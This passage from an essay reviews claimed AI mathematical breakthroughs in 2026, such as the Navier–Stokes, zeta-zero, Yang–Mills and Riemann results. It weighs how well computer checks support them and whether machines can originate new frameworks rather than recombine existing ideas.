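The score probably understates what Astra can do on paper, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

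Seventeen of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from the more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such a flow can break down. In its proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time although its energy stays finite. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force, and solving any one version is enough.

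About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and reached a solution 88 hours after the effort began. According to OpenAI, people contributed strategy rather than mathematics. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and told them about a related result that other agents had just found. They also used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups.

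A rumour also helped by indicating where to look. OpenAI started the project after hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related equations and had put their drafts into OpenAI's software, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

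OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the two men's use of its products helped to improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly. If so, the finished proof wasn't in the training data, though some of its ideas may still have come from the two men.

A computer checked the Lean version of the proof, but this is weaker evidence that the written proof is correct than it might seem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked Astra to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was not.

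They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code uses five, which gives a weaker result, and follows a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

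There is good evidence that the theorem is true, but less evidence that the 166-page paper explains why. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results from roughly 9% of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that most results used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. Finding new results therefore didn't require the huge group of agents used in the Navier–Stokes project.

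*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, and revised 14 others.

The October release includes a major result about the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new theorem is that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed upper bound below 1. The theorem has a Lean proof, which outsiders have rechecked. Its statement takes only nine lines of code, so an error there would be hard to miss.

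The evidence is much weaker for the results without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). At the end of November, Infobae still put the share of results with Lean proofs at about 42%.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. It isn't clear who posed all the questions. Some are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, people supplied even less than the published account suggests.

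### Later claims and what has been checked

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University disagrees, and in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. The dispute is over whether OpenAI proved the right theorem, which Lean can't settle.

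On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't fully understand. The same day, he and Buckmaster published a claim that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

Reports conflict about whether outsiders have checked the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified the proof, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) describes it as verified.

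The table shows how things stood at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Computer check | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Passed | The paper and the Lean proof differ |
| No zeta zeros beyond 7/8 | Passed, and repeated by outsiders | How original the method is |
| Special case of the Hodge conjecture, from the October release | No completed check reported | Whether the proof is correct |
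| October release as a whole | Passed for about 42% of main results | Whether the rest are correct |
| Yang–Mills existence | Passed | Whether the statement is strong enough |
| Riemann hypothesis | Passed | Conflicting reports of outside checks |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Incomplete, as part of the supporting calculation is unreleased | No outside check reported |

Even if every claim that has not been fully checked turned out to be false, the rest would still show that machines can prove theorems nobody had proved before.

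### Cases without a proof checker

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda thinks AI's success in mathematics won't carry over easily to other fields. He argues that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers. Three cases from 2026 offer evidence that does not rely on a proof checker.

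Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The test was how listeners responded, so nobody had to judge which arguments were best. This is good evidence that a machine can exceed experts at a skill that isn't a formal game. But it isn't evidence of new knowledge, since people can be persuaded of things that are false.

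In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory test can show whether an enzyme works, but not who had the idea. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to compare its output with everything the researchers had told it. If they had already reached the main conclusion, Claude would have returned what people put in.

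*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions from two unpublished research papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, and two papers are a small sample. Still, the agents could evidently do the engineering without producing research that the people who knew the subject best would accept.

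These cases fit Mukunda's view fairly well. They don't show that the difficulty is permanent, because a machine could also learn from slow or noisy tests if it had enough of them.

### Whether it is only recombination

A defender of the ceiling claim can accept the theorems but argue that the machines only rearranged human ideas. The zeta result gives this objection some support. According to Leech and colleagues, its manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official description, believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

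The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990), which help to make the objection more precise:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, such as a new chess opening.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things that made no sense before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

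The 512-point cap set and the 48-multiplication method are exploratory, since the rules that define a valid answer already existed. The zeta result looks combinational, at least from the description given with it. None of the cases is clearly transformational. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the Yang–Mills material has "little in the way of the new ideas" that physics needs.

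But combining known ideas can be very hard. The number theorist Frank Calegari says nobody had imagined that anyone could prove the zeta result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists wanted the result so much that they would probably have reconciled the two methods if doing so had been easy. Witten's remark implies only that people could have finished the Yang–Mills proof with more work, not that they had.

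The objection therefore narrows the ceiling claim from "machines can't exceed what people have achieved" to "machines can't originate a new framework". The narrower claim is more interesting, and theorems proved within existing frameworks don't refute it.

### A model that stops before Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this narrower claim by training a model only on what people knew in the early twentieth century and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Such a discovery would be transformational by most standards, because the theory replaced a force acting across space with the curvature of space and time.

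A computer could check part of the answer without new observations. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives this figure without any adjustable parameters. A model that derived this figure would have passed a demanding test.

How much a model would have to discover depends heavily on the date its training data ends. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to 1912 would start with these first steps toward general relativity, while one trained only on material up to 1900 would have to discover special relativity as well.

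Researchers also have to keep later knowledge out. A modern preface, a wrongly dated book or a prompt that suggests thinking about curved space could give the answer away. If judges who know the theory pick the best of 1,000 attempts, they also help the model, supplying up to 10 bits of selection in Ashby's sense. A fairer test would have the model choose its own best answer, or have a program choose using only data from the period.

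The Ranke-4B models, announced in late 2025, were trained from scratch on text up to fixed historical dates, the earliest of them 1913. Their makers intended them for historical research, not as a test of scientific discovery. They have 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so if one failed to find general relativity, we would learn little about what a larger model could do. Even a large model might fail simply because far less text survives from before 1915 than today's models train on.

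### Whether human discoveries would pass

Einstein built general relativity on existing mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann told him about it. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection, which suggests that the ideas they needed were available to anyone able to combine them. A standard that rules out borrowed ideas would rule out these discoveries too, as with Turing's reply about teachers.

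Einstein would meet a standard that requires transformational work, but nearly every working scientist would fail it. Most published mathematics combines known methods or explores an existing theory. A machine that did this better than all living mathematicians would exceed human ability in most of what mathematicians do, even if none of its work were transformational.

Humanity has produced new frameworks many times, and there is no clear case of a machine doing so. Machines also depend on the frameworks people built, which is why Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a "victory of human mathematics". That is a fair statement about credit, but this dependence doesn't show a limit on what machines can do, since every living mathematician depends on the same frameworks.

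Caraiani also says that knowing why something is true is crucial in mathematics, which is close to Deutsch's view that knowledge consists of explanations. By this standard a million lines of Lean code are a poor discovery until somebody understands them. But a result can be useful before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands the claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, but he says it has simplified his work by removing technical difficulties.
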